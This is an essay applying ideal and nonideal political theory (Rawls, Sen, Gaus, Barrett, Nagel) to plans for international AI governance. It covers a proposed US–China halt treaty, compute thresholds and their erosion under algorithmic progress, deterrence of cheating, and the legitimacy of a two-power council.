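1. People should care about the arrangements they will eventually live under, as well as next year's.
2. Some reforms that help now make a better arrangement harder to reach later, or rule it out.
3. So people who always pick the reform with the largest immediate gain may get stuck with something worse than they could have had.
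4. They can't tell which reforms have this effect without some idea of the better arrangement.
5. So they need a long-term target, and should sometimes choose a step towards it over a larger gain today.

Philosophers often use a mountain range to explain how people get stuck. Height stands for justice, and distance stands for how much two societies' institutions differ. A climber who always walks uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill, and then has to go down before getting any higher. Sen said that nobody needs to know about Everest to compare two lower mountains. A. John Simmons, defending Rawls in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), replied that it matters little which of two lower peaks is higher if only one of them is on the way to the highest.

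Carroll (2016), in *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, calls this the Everest landscape and contrasts it with a Fuji landscape, which has only one peak. On Fuji every uphill path leads to the summit, so a climber who can tell up from down doesn't need a target. The argument therefore depends on which kind of landscape we are in.

The shape of the landscape depends on how strongly institutions affect one another. Gaus (2018), in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, shows this with a model that the biologist Stuart Kauffman built for genes. The model has *N* features, and the value of each depends on *K* of the others. If *K* is zero, each feature adds its own amount and the landscape is smooth. If *K* is *N* − 1, changing one feature can alter the value of all the rest, so a society's score does not help predict the score of its nearest neighbour.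 Gaus, a critic of ideal theory, thinks that real institutions interact enough to make the landscape rugged. The theorem of the second best relies on the same kind of interaction.

The order of reforms matters too. Take the welfare state and open borders again, but suppose, as Jacob Barrett does, that the two could work well together. If opening the borders first would turn voters against the welfare state, reformers should build the welfare state first. Someone who looked at each reform separately would have no reason to prefer either order.

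### An early agreement that could block or prepare a stronger one

Suppose Washington and Beijing turned their AI dialogue into a modest agreement in 2027. Each government would give notice of large training runs, test models before release and share the results, but neither would limit training. This would be better than a hotline, but would it make a later halt easier or harder?

In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and judges how easily they could recover from each. He rates four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and a state's refusal to accept inspections. Six are difficult to reverse, such as losing track of existing chips. The five he rates as almost impossible to reverse are two improvements in methods, the development of catastrophically dangerous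 models, their release, and the release of models that act autonomously.

The modest agreement could block a halt by allowing training to continue. A laboratory could give proper notice, pass the tests and produce a model able to automate AI research. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few. Its files might take up about a terabyte, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to watch what people did with small clusters as well as large ones, a much harder job than the one in MIRI's draft. Businesses would also come to depend on the new models, and Barnett considers that dependence difficult to reverse.

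The same agreement could also prepare for a halt. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as stopping it, because every option requires governments to know where the chips are and how they are being used. Including a shared register of large data centres in the agreement would give officials practice at checking each other's declarations. Negotiators interested only in next year's accidents might drop the register to save time, since sharing test results is more immediately useful to them. Negotiators who had a halt in mind would probably insist on it, so in this case considering a distant regime would improve a small present decision.

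Barnett admits that monitoring chips is less useful to governments that would settle for legal liability or company reports. The fifteen items on his list also cover only the mistake of locking in too little restraint, but a government can lock itself into too much. Under MIRI's draft, a state that left the agreement would have to give up its AI chips, and the two governments on the council would have little reason to surrender their power if the danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared.

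### How little anyone knows about distant arrangements

Gaus agrees that the ground is rugged, and concludes that this makes the target hard to find. In his main example, a society decides four things: which public goods to supply, how to supply private goods, how to distribute incomes and how to allocate jobs. It can leave each decision to a market, a bureaucracy or a vote. That makes 81 possible societies, and with ten decisions there would be 59,049. Someone with a market socialist ideal might score four of them like this:

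| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| Step away from the ideal | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Putting public goods to a vote brings the society closer to the ideal but makes it worse for now, because the rich can use their money to control the vote. Having officials distribute incomes makes the society fairer but moves it further from self-government. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice", and in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* he describes one side of it as "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" (quoted in *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, 2017).

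If the society stayed at 40 whenever the attempt failed, aiming for the ideal would beat the local improvement only if 40 + 60*p* were more than 60, which requires a chance of success, *p*, above a third. Gaus doubts that anyone could honestly say whether the chance is that high. Social scientists know something about markets for private goods because they have watched them work, but they have never watched the ideal society or most of the societies on the way to it. Barrett adds evidence from Philip Tetlock's studies, in which even talented forecasters did little better than chance when predicting much more than ten years ahead.

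For AI, this means we should be less confident about a plan's effects the further it departs from present practice. Officials can predict fairly well what a duty to report accidents within a day would do. They know less about the effects of having American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's data centres, and very little about those of a worldwide ban on certain research that lasted for decades. MIRI's draft needs all of these at once, along with a new international staff. Many of its articles have precedents in older treaties, but no older treaty combined them, and Gaus's worry is about how the parts would affect one another.

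People also disagree about the map. According to Carroll, drawing one requires a standard of justice, a list of the features that matter, a way to score societies by those features, a judgement about which societies are similar, and a measure of the distance between them. Two people who differ on any of these may put the summit in different places or draw different routes to it. A halt run by two governments is near the top of a map where height means a low risk of extinction, but it might be at the bottom of a valley on a map where concentrated power counts heavily against a society, so moving towards it would mean going downhill. Carroll concludes that a target can guide people only if they all judge from one perspective, which he finds implausible, or if moral innovation is widespread.

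Consulting more people only partly helps in finding better alternatives. According to the introduction to the symposium on Gaus's book, a diverse society can imagine more of them than a homogeneous one, but its members disagree about what to look for. Complete plans for governing AI mostly come from small teams with a shared view of the danger. Their agreement makes it easier to write a consistent plan, but also easier to overlook a better regime.

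### How sure a government would have to be

A calculation with invented numbers shows how confident a government should be in a distant regime before working towards it. The government can pass a local reform that gains 1 unit of safety for certain, or it can take a step towards the regime. The step loses 2 units now, perhaps because it exposes some secrets to a rival, and gains 20 later if the regime is both the right one and reachable. If *p* is the chance that both are true, the step gains 20*p* − 2 units on average, which is more than the reform gains only if *p* is above 0.15.

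A 15 per cent chance is harder to reach than it sounds because it is a joint probability. If the regime has a 39 per cent chance of being right, and a 39 per cent chance of being reachable if it is right, the joint chance is just above 15 per cent. Barrett would add a third condition, that this particular step leads to the regime at all, and each condition would then need a chance of about 53 per cent.

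Claims that a complete ideal can be reached deserve particular suspicion. *The Function of the Ideal in Liberal Democratic Contexts* argues that no faction in an established liberal democracy can carry out a complete ideal, because legislatures, agencies, regional governments and international bodies each control part of the rules. Regional and local governments account for about 40 per cent of public spending in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Reformers have still won major changes against opposition, including bans on child labour and the end of legal segregation, but they won them one at a time. The article concludes that an ideal can't be a blueprint in such countries, though it can help people judge smaller goals. Barrett's redundancy argument limits even that use, because people could judge the smaller goals by the values behind the ideal.

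A halt like MIRI's would need the cooperation of at least the president, the Senate, Congress as a whole (for the new penalties), the Supreme Court and the Chinese leadership. If each had an 80 per cent chance of cooperating, independently of the others, the chance that all five would is 33 per cent. A government that also thought the halt had a 50 per cent chance of being the right policy would put the chance of both at about 16 per cent, which barely passes. The decisions are probably not independent, though, because one terrible accident could persuade Washington and Beijing in the same week. MIRI is counting on something like that.

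The 15 per cent figure rests on two further assumptions, and both concern lock-in. It assumes that the local reform rules out the distant regime completely, and that a failed step costs nothing beyond the original 2 units. Suppose instead that a government which takes the reform keeps a fraction *k* of its chance of reaching the regime later, and that a step towards a wrong or unreachable regime leaves it stuck with an extra loss of *L*. The step then beats the reform only if

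*p* > (3 + *L*) / (20(1 − *k*) + *L*)

The table gives the chance required in six cases.

| | No extra loss | Extra loss of 5 | Extra loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reform rules the regime out | 15% | 32% | 43% |
| Local reform leaves half the chance | 30% | 53% | 65% |

A target is useful because a local reform can lock a government out of the distant regime. If the reform leaves the regime within reach, the government can take the certain gain and decide later, so the chance of achieving the regime must be twice as high to justify a step toward it now. The case for the target is weaker if that step is hard to reverse, because a government that guesses wrong can't go back. An official therefore has to ask whether the reform or the step would be harder to undo. The modest agreement without a chip register belongs in the top row if dangerous models would arrive before a second round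 of talks. If the agreement includes the register, it preserves some chance of achieving the regime, and the official should be slower to give it up for a more ambitious plan.

People who fear extinction will object that 20 units is far too low a value for the right regime. If it were worth 1,000 and a mistake caused no extra loss, a 0.3 per cent chance of getting it would be enough. But a regime powerful enough to prevent extinction could also go badly wrong. If getting stuck with the wrong one meant a loss of 500, the required chance would be about 34 per cent. When both the possible gain and the possible loss are this large, the immediate gains and losses hardly matter, and the answer depends on how the two large numbers compare. Counting only one of them makes the answer look much more certain than it is.

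### A target that moves

Karl Popper attacked the idea of a fixed political destination in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Setting an ultimate aim and then moving towards it "is futile if we admit that the aim may be considerably changed" on the way, he wrote, because the steps already taken may lead away from the new aim, and the same could happen again after every change of direction. Gaus similarly argues, about the market socialist, that living in a society halfway to the ideal would teach people so much that they would almost certainly rate the ideal differently.

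One version of the moving-target objection is that people change their minds about what is best. MIRI gave up the idea of a strong central authority for verification between its tentative draft and its November 2025 text. A diplomat who had spent that time winning support for the authority would have been promoting something its designers no longer wanted.

In the other version, people's aims stay the same but the world changes, so a different arrangement now serves those aims best. Limits on computing are an example. Suppose training methods keep improving threefold a year, the rate MIRI's drafters cite. After two years, a training run achieves what would have taken nine times as much computing at the start, or 36 times as much if methods improve sixfold a year. A threshold that stays at 10^24 FLOP then permits the equivalent of 9 × 10^24 or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP with the original methods, roughly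 3 or 12 times what DeepSeek-V3 took.

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 2024 estimate from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of 2.7 a year. A similar estimate for image recognition is a halving every 9 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer figure of about 6 times a year for modern models, but uses 3 in its conservative calculation. The newer figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. As a check, it looked for individual models that matched an earlier model's ability with less computing. Barnett gives a range from 3 to 60.

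| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14.3 months (slow end of the 2024 interval) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Halving every 8.4 months (its central figure) | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |
| The conservative figure in *From AGI to ASI* | 3 times | 9 times |
| The newer figure for modern models | 6 times | 36 times |
| Halving every 4.5 months (fast end of the 2024 interval) | 6.3 times | 40 times |
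| The top of Barnett's range | 60 times | 3,600 times |

A drafter who wanted a single number could defend anything from 3 to 40, and a threshold would last for years or months depending on the number chosen.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives some reason to worry less. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to computing, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the study period, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. If that is right, a cap on computing would slow the most advanced developers considerably. But the study also found that technical progress matters most below the frontier, where a cap as low as MIRI's would put every developer. Some developers also needed up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same ability, so under a single cap a skilled laboratory could build a much more capable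 model than a less skilled one.

The limit on unregistered clusters would have to tighten along with the limit on training runs. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered would take two years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP today. If training efficiency tripled each year, in two years the same chips could match that run in 81 days, and if it grew sixfold each year, in 20 days. To keep the original margin, the limit would have to fall below two chips in the first case and below half a chip in the second. Barnett expects limits on computing to become infeasible eventually if methods keep improving, for example when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

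### Writing revision into the plan

Some drafters have planned for improvements in algorithms and hardware. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and lets the Commission change the figure as these improvements occur. MIRI's draft relies partly on its research ban, which would slow them. If the ban cut a threefold yearly gain to 1.5-fold, for instance, the gain over two years would fall from ninefold to 2.25-fold. The draft also lets officials change the thresholds, but a change lasts only if the United States and China both approve it.

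The need for joint approval could be a serious weakness. To keep pace with threefold gains, the council would have to halve the threshold about every seven and a half months, and with sixfold gains about every four and a half. Each cut would require the two governments voting on it to give something up. A safer design might lower the threshold on a fixed schedule unless the council voted to stop, so the threshold would keep falling during a deadlock. The schedule could be too fast if the research ban succeeded, but the council would then find it easy to agree to relax it.

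A schedule only helps with changes to a number, such as the training threshold. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work on a problem for longer, as they do with reasoning models. Barnett notes that if this made models dangerously capable, governments might have to monitor their use as well as their training. That would require a different kind of inspection, which adjusting the training threshold would not provide.

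The two kinds of change affect earlier work differently. An official who built a chip register to support a limit of 10^24 will still need it when the limit drops to 10^23. But an official who had trained inspectors only to recognise large training runs would have to start again if the danger came from small clusters running finished models. Popper's objection is strongest in the second kind of case, where the revision makes earlier steps wasteful or harmful.

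### Partial and provisional targets

Defenders of ideal theory usually argue that a target can be limited to a few features that any good society would have, and that people can revise it as they learn.

Barrett answers that a partial target becomes hard to assess once it includes anything that isn't obvious. People can see without ideal theory that a good society would have no slavery, but the value of less obvious features depends on what surrounds them. For example, a government might adopt the partial target that some authority should know the location of every large AI cluster. The list would support trust between rivals if inspections worked, but without them a hostile state could use it to choose what to bomb. The government therefore needs the rest of the plan to judge whether to pursue this target.

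Barrett argues that calling a target provisional doesn't solve the problem that it will change. If a government expects to revise its idea of the best regime before reaching it, it has little reason to give up gains it is sure of for the current version. He compares this to choosing between two drugs. One has a small chance of curing a disease and a large chance of causing only serious side effects, while the other will almost certainly help a good deal. A doctor should usually prescribe the second, even though it can't cure the disease. Barrett thinks people can look after the long run better by choosing reforms that teach them something and leave room to change course. He would still use a best guess about the ideal to break a tie.

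His answer seems right about expensive and irreversible steps, but it may undervalue a provisional target when the steps are cheap. People who expect to change their minds will look for steps they can undo, which reduces the extra loss from a mistake and moves them to the left of the table. But a plan they expect to revise is also less likely to be right, so *p* falls too. Opening a few data centres to foreign inspectors for a trial year would cost fairly little, and governments could stop it. A provisional plan is a reasonable basis for running that trial, but not for dismantling the chip industry.

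A distant regime may also matter more as a tie-breaker for AI than Barrett's phrase suggests. Governments with small teams and little information will often have to choose among several modest measures that seem roughly equal in immediate value. The distant regime could then determine many of these choices, even if it deserves only a little weight.

### Gillis's defence of ideal governance

Some critics think that describing a distant regime does damage, though much of this debate assumes it is at worst a waste of effort. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, Rory Gillis defended AI ideal governance against the charges that it is dangerous, demotivating and useless for action.

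Critics call utopian planning dangerous partly because it could impose one way of life on everyone. Robert Nozick listed dozens of very different people, from Wittgenstein and Picasso to Hugh Hefner, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. Gillis replies that planners can design institutions without telling people how to live, and that some utopias consist mostly of freedom. He cites a poll by the writer Holden Karnofsky in which a free, Nozick-like utopia did much better than less liberal ones. Critics since Popper have also worried that people will use an attractive goal to excuse terrible means. Gillis answers that people can treat a utopia as a possible destination and update it when they think of something better.

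That is a fair answer to the claim that every ideal leads to fanaticism. It is less reassuring for a complete regime with enforcement powers, since no one can undo the bombing of a data centre. A treaty's drafters should have to justify such powers by the danger they prevent, not by the appeal of the finished regime.

Critics who find ideal plans demotivating say that a large gap between the plan and the present makes people despair, that strange plans put them off, and that warnings about extinction move them more. Gillis replies that different things inspire different people, citing examples such as Al Gore's speech about a worldwide information network and the role of science fiction in Silicon Valley. These examples show that a vision of technology can excite people, but they are weak evidence that a plan for institutions can, because Gore was promising cheap communication and better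 health care, and hardly anyone is as excited by an inspectorate.

Gillis argues that goals affect present policy. If people want machines to do only the dull work, governments should encourage AI that works alongside humans, but if they want machines to do all work, a universal basic income becomes more important. He accepts that AI's path is very uncertain, and suggests strategies that don't depend on particular technical claims and could reach their goal by several routes. He adds that drawing up a plan can clarify what people want even if they never carry it out.

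His advice about uncertainty counts against the most detailed plans. A regime built on counting training computation depends on dangerous models continuing to need many chips to train. A looser goal, such as a public authority able to stop a dangerous project, would still make sense if training methods changed. Detailed drafts are still useful for finding gaps, as MIRI's conflicting deadlines showed, but a government can learn from a draft's mistakes without making the draft its goal.

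One reader of Gillis's post objected that plans for the distant future sound strange. The reader argued that a medieval European would have been baffled by a secular democracy where peasants read and write and women do skilled intellectual work. AI could change society at least as much, so any honest account of good institutions after that change will sound bizarre. The reader thought this a serious problem for a field that already struggled for respectability, and said that advocates of such work needed a better argument that it wouldn't discredit everyone else's. Gillis first suggested that plans for the near future needn't sound odd, but the reader answered that research groups already worked on those. Gillis then conceded that he hadn't taken the problem seriously enough.

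In the calculation, lost credibility counts against the step towards the target, and with a prize of 20, each additional unit lost raises the required chance by 5 percentage points. The size of the loss has probably changed since the exchange. Presidents now sign documents about "super intelligence", so the subject no longer sounds eccentric, although a rule that makes people declare 17 chips still might. The loss also depends on who is speaking. A research institute can publish a draft treaty at little risk to its reputation, which already rests on such views. A legislator trying to pass a reporting law could lose votes for it by endorsing the treaty, and opponents may try to tie the two together even if the legislator never mentions the treaty.

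## Where the analogy with designing a just society fails

Rawls, Sen and Gaus wrote about just societies, so their arguments apply to plans for AI only by analogy. A theorist designs institutions for a just society, and a planner similarly designs the right regime for frontier AI. People might use either design as a benchmark, a target or a gauge. If the two projects are alike, any objection to one, or defence of it, also applies to the other.

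A complete plan for governing advanced AI and a theory of the just society both describe institutions that do not exist, but they differ in what the institutions are for, how far the designer trusts people to obey, whether anyone rules over all the parties, and what could give anyone the right to impose the design. Some of these differences make the plan easier to defend than the theory, and others make it harder.

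### A ceiling on risk instead of a perfect society

Rawls wanted to know what perfect justice would be. Most people who plan regimes for frontier AI have the more limited aim of keeping the chance of a catastrophe below some level. Engineers routinely work this way. Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to have a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour, and officials can certify aircraft to that standard without agreeing on what the perfect aircraft would be.

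This helps the planners answer Sen's argument from disagreement. The three philosophers who quarrelled over the flute could agree on a limit to risk for different reasons. All three could accept, for example, that no company may run a one in ten risk of killing everyone.

The same feature weakens the claim of any particular plan, because several regimes might stay below the ceiling. Here are three, with invented numbers:

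| Regime | Chance of catastrophe in a year | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Halt enforced by two great powers | 0.02% | 1% |
| Licensing in every major country | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| International minimum standards | 0.5% | 22% |

If people will accept a 5 per cent chance over fifty years, the halt and the licences both pass, so the ceiling gives no reason to prefer the halt. At 2 per cent only the halt passes, and at 25 per cent all three do. The choice of plan therefore depends almost entirely on where the ceiling is set. A seventy-year-old whose illness a new AI model might help to cure has a reason to accept more risk than a healthy twenty-year-old, and people who are not yet born would presumably want less risk than either. How to weigh their claims is a question about justice. It is a much smaller question than what a perfect society would be, but planners can't avoid it by talking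 only about safety.

They also have to know how large the risk is. Aviation engineers can estimate failure rates from parts that have flown for millions of hours. Nobody has comparable records for the loss of control over a highly capable model, so people who agree on the risk ceiling can still disagree about which regimes stay under it, as MIRI and its critics do. Evidence could narrow this disagreement because it is about facts, though perhaps not before governments have to decide.

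A ceiling can be written in one sentence, without the fifteen articles in MIRI's draft. Officials could compare a policy with it directly, so Barrett's redundancy argument applies here too. But a complete plan, unlike that sentence, can show that at least one set of institutions might meet the ceiling. Anyone who claims that governments could never enforce a limit on training then has to say which part of the plan would fail. That makes a detailed draft worth writing even for people who would prefer a different regime.

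### Cheats and honest accidents

Critics of ideal theory often complain about Rawls's assumption of full compliance. The complaint mostly misses arms-control treaties, whose drafters expect governments to cheat.

A simple calculation shows how such drafters think. Suppose a government would gain *G* by secretly training a banned model. Inspectors catch it with probability *d*, and a catch leads to punishment with probability *e*. A punished government loses the gain and suffers a further loss of *F*. Cheating then has a negative expected payoff only if

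*de* > *G* / (*G* + *F*)

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the punishment is 30, *de* has to be above 25 per cent to deter cheating. Inspectors who catch 80 per cent of cheats are good enough if punishment always follows. If political allies block the punishment three times out of four, *de* falls to 20 per cent, and cheating is worthwhile even though the inspectors catch the same share of cheats as before.

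A drafter can reintroduce Rawls's assumption here by expecting governments to cheat when they train models but to act honestly when they judge violations. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, so for either country *e* depends almost entirely on what the other is willing to do alone. This is a stronger objection to AI treaties than the claim that their drafters are naive about cheating.

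AI is also harder to plan for than arms control. A state doesn't assemble a warhead by accident, but OpenAI did not intend to attack Hugging Face. A developer could follow every rule in a treaty and still lose control of a model. So full compliance remains a useful assumption for testing a plan. If the risk stayed above the ceiling even when everyone obeyed the rules, better inspection could not fix the plan. Minimum standards that allowed companies to train models nobody could control would fail this test. Much of the appeal of a halt is that it would pass easily.

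A halt is more vulnerable to cheating. The more a treaty forbids, the further ahead a lone cheat can get, so strict rules raise the gain from cheating, *G*. If *G* rises from 10 to 60 while the punishment stays at 30, *de* has to be above 67 per cent instead of 25. The strictest regime may therefore be the safest if everyone obeys but also one of the easiest to break. Comparing plans requires knowing both how safe each would be under full compliance and how easily it could be broken, and a theory that assumes full compliance addresses only the first.

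### Rivals with no common ruler

Rawls imagined a society closed off from others, with a state that can impose its rules on everyone. No authority has that power over frontier AI. Companies can move, customers can buy from abroad, and governments can refuse to sign treaties they dislike.

Rawls asked much less of relations between states than he did of a closed society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, he thought that states would agree to deal fairly with one another, under principles largely like those of existing international law, and that this fairness would not require economic justice. A planner who designs worldwide institutions from scratch therefore goes further than Rawls was willing to.

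A planner may feel forced to seek a regime that covers every country. Suppose any government has a 20 per cent chance of failing to enforce its AI rules. In a closed society, a reckless developer then has a 20 per cent chance of escaping the rules. If the developer could set up in any of five countries, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them fails is 67 per cent. This is a strong reason to want a regime that covers every country, but also a reason to doubt that anyone can build one, since each additional government has to be persuaded and might fail to enforce the rules.

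A planner also cannot start from nothing, as Rawls's imaginary founders do when they choose principles for the whole structure of their society at once. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe count in which national authorities launched 154 initiatives to regulate AI between 2015 and 2021, and international organisations launched 166. It describes the result as a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution. Research on regime complexes in other fields has found that old rules shape new ones, that governments and companies turn to whichever body suits them, and that parallel negotiations produce contradictory rules. A new AI agency would have to compete with the existing bodies, and a government that disliked its decisions could turn to one of them instead.

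Because many international rules and institutions already exist, officials don't always need to create new ones. Tallberg and colleagues describe three ways international rules for AI can develop. Lawyers can reinterpret existing rules, for instance by applying the laws of war to autonomous weapons. Governments can amend an existing treaty, as they did in 2015 when they changed the 1968 Vienna road traffic convention to deal with self-driving vehicles. Or they can negotiate a new framework. Complete plans almost always propose the third, so an official who started from such a plan could easily overlook an amendment that would achieve some of the same goals within a few years.

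On the whole, the setting weakens the case for complete plans. Worldwide coverage is more valuable there than it would be in a closed society, but it is also harder to get, and officials have other ways to proceed.

### Nagel on justice without a state

A plan for AI also needs someone with the right to impose it. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that the full demands of justice apply only where people share a sovereign state (*El problema de la justicia global*, authorised Spanish translation, 2015).

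Nagel starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that people can work out by reasoning what justice requires, but can achieve it only if they all keep up the same patterns of conduct for years. Nobody can rely on the others to do so without some assurance, and Nagel thinks that in a large population only law backed by a monopoly of force can provide it. Selfishness is only part of the problem, because a few defectors can unsettle the arrangement even where most people share an ideal of justice.

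Nagel then asks what people owe one another where no such law exists. On the cosmopolitan view, everyone owes fairness to everyone else, and separate states are an unfortunate obstacle to it. On what he calls the political conception, the demand for economic and social equality arises only within a state. A state forces its rules on citizens and claims to act in their name, so citizens are partly responsible for the rules and can ask why the rules leave some of them worse off. A country's immigration rules may change a foreigner's life, but the country doesn't make them in the foreigner's name or expect the foreigner to endorse them. On this view, it owes foreigners respect for their human rights, but not equal consideration. Nagel finds the choice between the two views difficult and thinks the political one is probably right.

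Nagel was writing about poverty and inequality, and his argument works differently for catastrophes. Even on the political conception, some duties don't depend on a shared state. People everywhere have a claim to bodily safety, and a state has a right to be left alone only as long as it doesn't harm others. A government that lets its companies expose foreigners to a serious risk of death already violates those duties. Planners can therefore justify limits on dangerous training without first showing that the world is a single political community. They would have much more trouble using Nagel's argument to show that Brazilians are owed a share of the profits from American AI.

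Hobbes did not worry about the lack of a world government because each sovereign could keep its own subjects reasonably safe and prosperous. That reasoning fails if an accident at one laboratory could kill people in every country.

But the stronger a regime becomes, the more justice people will demand of it. Nagel expects that any international authority able to impose its decisions would face pressure for democracy and a fair division of burdens, and he thinks this is partly why rich countries resist such authorities. He regards ordinary treaties as "pure" contracts, in which independent states bargain for their own interests and nothing guarantees a just result. Trager's certification scheme, under which a country that falls short loses trade, is fairly close to such a contract. MIRI's draft is far from one, because it would control what scientists in every member state may publish and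 let two governments change the rules for all the others. Calling it only a safety agreement is therefore not a good reason to leave fairness until later.

### Objections, and a reason to expect an unjust start

Several philosophers have rejected Nagel's sharp line between states and everything else. According to Harry (2005), in *Nagel's Atlas*, A. J. Julius starts from Nagel's assumptions and concludes that justice is global anyway. Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, deny that global justice needs a strong state. They argue that existing bodies such as the International Labour Organization and the World Trade Organization already give rise to demands beyond basic humanitarian aid.

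Nagel considered a compromise between the cosmopolitan view and his own, in which people owe one another more justice the more closely their institutions connect them. He would then owe something to the worker in the Philippines who assembles his computer, but less than to the Californian who picks his lettuce. He found this less plausible than either view, because governments bargain with one another over trade rules and don't make them in the name of the individuals they affect.

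For AI, the intermediate position looks more convincing than Nagel allowed. A trade bargain mostly fixes its terms in advance. An AI regime would have to keep changing its thresholds as training methods improved, so a state that joined would be accepting decisions not yet made. A state with no vote on those decisions would have a stronger complaint than one that had agreed to the terms of a bad trade deal.

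Nagel ended by speculating about how just global institutions might arise. He argued that power usually comes before legitimacy. Someone concentrates power for their own benefit, and the people under it then demand a say. His main example was the United States, whose founders protected slavery to get all thirteen former colonies to agree. Later struggles for equality there were possible only because a central government existed to fight over. He expected global justice to come, if it came at all, through plainly unjust structures that the most powerful states could tolerate. He thought unjust regimes help because they "create the centralized power that can then be contested", in the English wording quoted in Ella (2023), *Nagel's Theory of an Illegitimate Global Power Regime*.

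MIRI's two-member council fits this description closely. If Nagel is right, its unfairness to smaller states is no reason to reject it, and a drafter who insisted on a fair council from the start might get no council at all. That would help planners significantly, but the history is less encouraging than Nagel suggests. American reformers had votes, labour and, in the end, an army on their side. Smaller states would have little leverage over a council that did not need their money or their chips. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have held their vetoes since 1945, and they kept them when that council was enlarged in the 1960s. Contesting power seems to work when the powerful depend on the people under them, and advanced AI might well reduce that dependence.

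So Nagel's speculation supports an unfair beginning only if the plan gives outsiders some way to change it, such as an expiry date. If the two-member council lapsed after ten years unless two thirds of all members voted to renew it, Washington and Beijing would get the control they need in order to sign, and the other members would have something to bargain with later.

### Can anyone judge an institution before it exists?

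Nagel wrote that the motives that lead people to support just institutions give no clear guidance where the conditions for those institutions are missing. He thought people could be ready to support such institutions if they became possible, but could otherwise express little except frustration.

A view called practice-dependence raises the doubt in a more general form. It holds that the content, scope and justification of principles depend on the practices they are meant to govern. *'Recover it from the facts as we know them'* traces the view's explicit formulation to a 2008 article by the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni. The view goes further than the claim, which everyone accepts, that institutions affect how to carry out a principle. Sangiovanni's article illustrates that weaker claim in its opening, reproduced in Levy (2007), *Onto the reading list*, with the example that the policies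 which best achieve justice in Corsica will differ from those that do so in Poland. Nagel's political conception is an example of practice-dependence, since it makes the demand for equality depend on the existence of a state.

If principles come from practices, it is unclear what anyone can say about a practice that doesn't exist. A philosopher couldn't say how a chip inspectorate ought to vote until one existed, and by then its founders would have already decided how it votes. *Out of Practice* (2024) raises a related worry about existing practices, arguing that practice-dependent approaches which treat justice as a limit on politics can't explain how people can criticise their own practices.

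One reply is that AI governance already includes practices with purposes, such as export controls, safety institutes, the White House accord and the EU's rules, and people can ask what those purposes imply. The purpose of an outside audit, for instance, is reason enough not to let a company dismiss its auditor for finding faults.

Another reply is that people can judge a practice from a detailed enough description. Practice-dependence then unexpectedly supports complete plans, because whether small countries deserve a vote depends on what the regime would do to them. They might reasonably accept a consultative role if it only checks their regulators and restricts some of their trade, but they have a much stronger claim to help decide when other states may bomb a data centre on their territory, which MIRI's Article XII allows. A proposal for "international oversight of AI" is too vague for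 anyone to judge who should have a vote.

The description can't replace experience, though. Practice-dependent theorists often ask how the participants in an institution understand it, and an inspectorate that exists only on paper has no participants. Its inspectors might come to see themselves as technical advisers or as police, and each role would need different standards. That is a good reason to reopen the fairness provisions of any draft, along with its numerical thresholds, after a few years of operation.

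### Legitimacy in global AI governance

Political scientists and philosophers have started to ask what would make global rules for AI legitimate, meaning roughly that the rule-makers have the right to make them. Tallberg and colleagues divide the subject by means of two ideals. Justice concerns who owes what to whom, and democracy concerns who has political power over whom. Each ideal can apply to the way people make rules or to the results:

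| | How people make the rules | What the rules lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Does the process treat like cases alike? | Who gets the benefits of AI, and who bears the costs? |
| Democracy | Do the people affected have a say? | Can they hold the rule-makers to account, and do the rules respond to what they want? |

Tallberg and colleagues think that researchers have neglected how benefits and burdens are distributed and how much say the public has in making the rules. Discussions of fairness in AI have mostly been about biased programs, such as recruitment software that favours men. But a program could treat every applicant alike and pass a test for bias while automation took jobs away from whole regions. Some remedies for those losses would lie outside AI policy, for instance in trade rules.

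Tallberg and colleagues point out that the same rule can be legitimate or not depending on who adopts it. Google and an expert group appointed by the EU have both said that AI should not reinforce unfair biases. A company can choose that rule and later drop it, whereas a legislature has to answer to voters for it. The difference matters for AI because companies and private standards bodies already write many of the guidelines. International organisations have opened up to outside groups over recent decades, but a large technology company can afford to attend every meeting and a small charity usually can't. Tallberg and colleagues therefore want researchers to find out who takes part and who changes the result, as well as who is invited.

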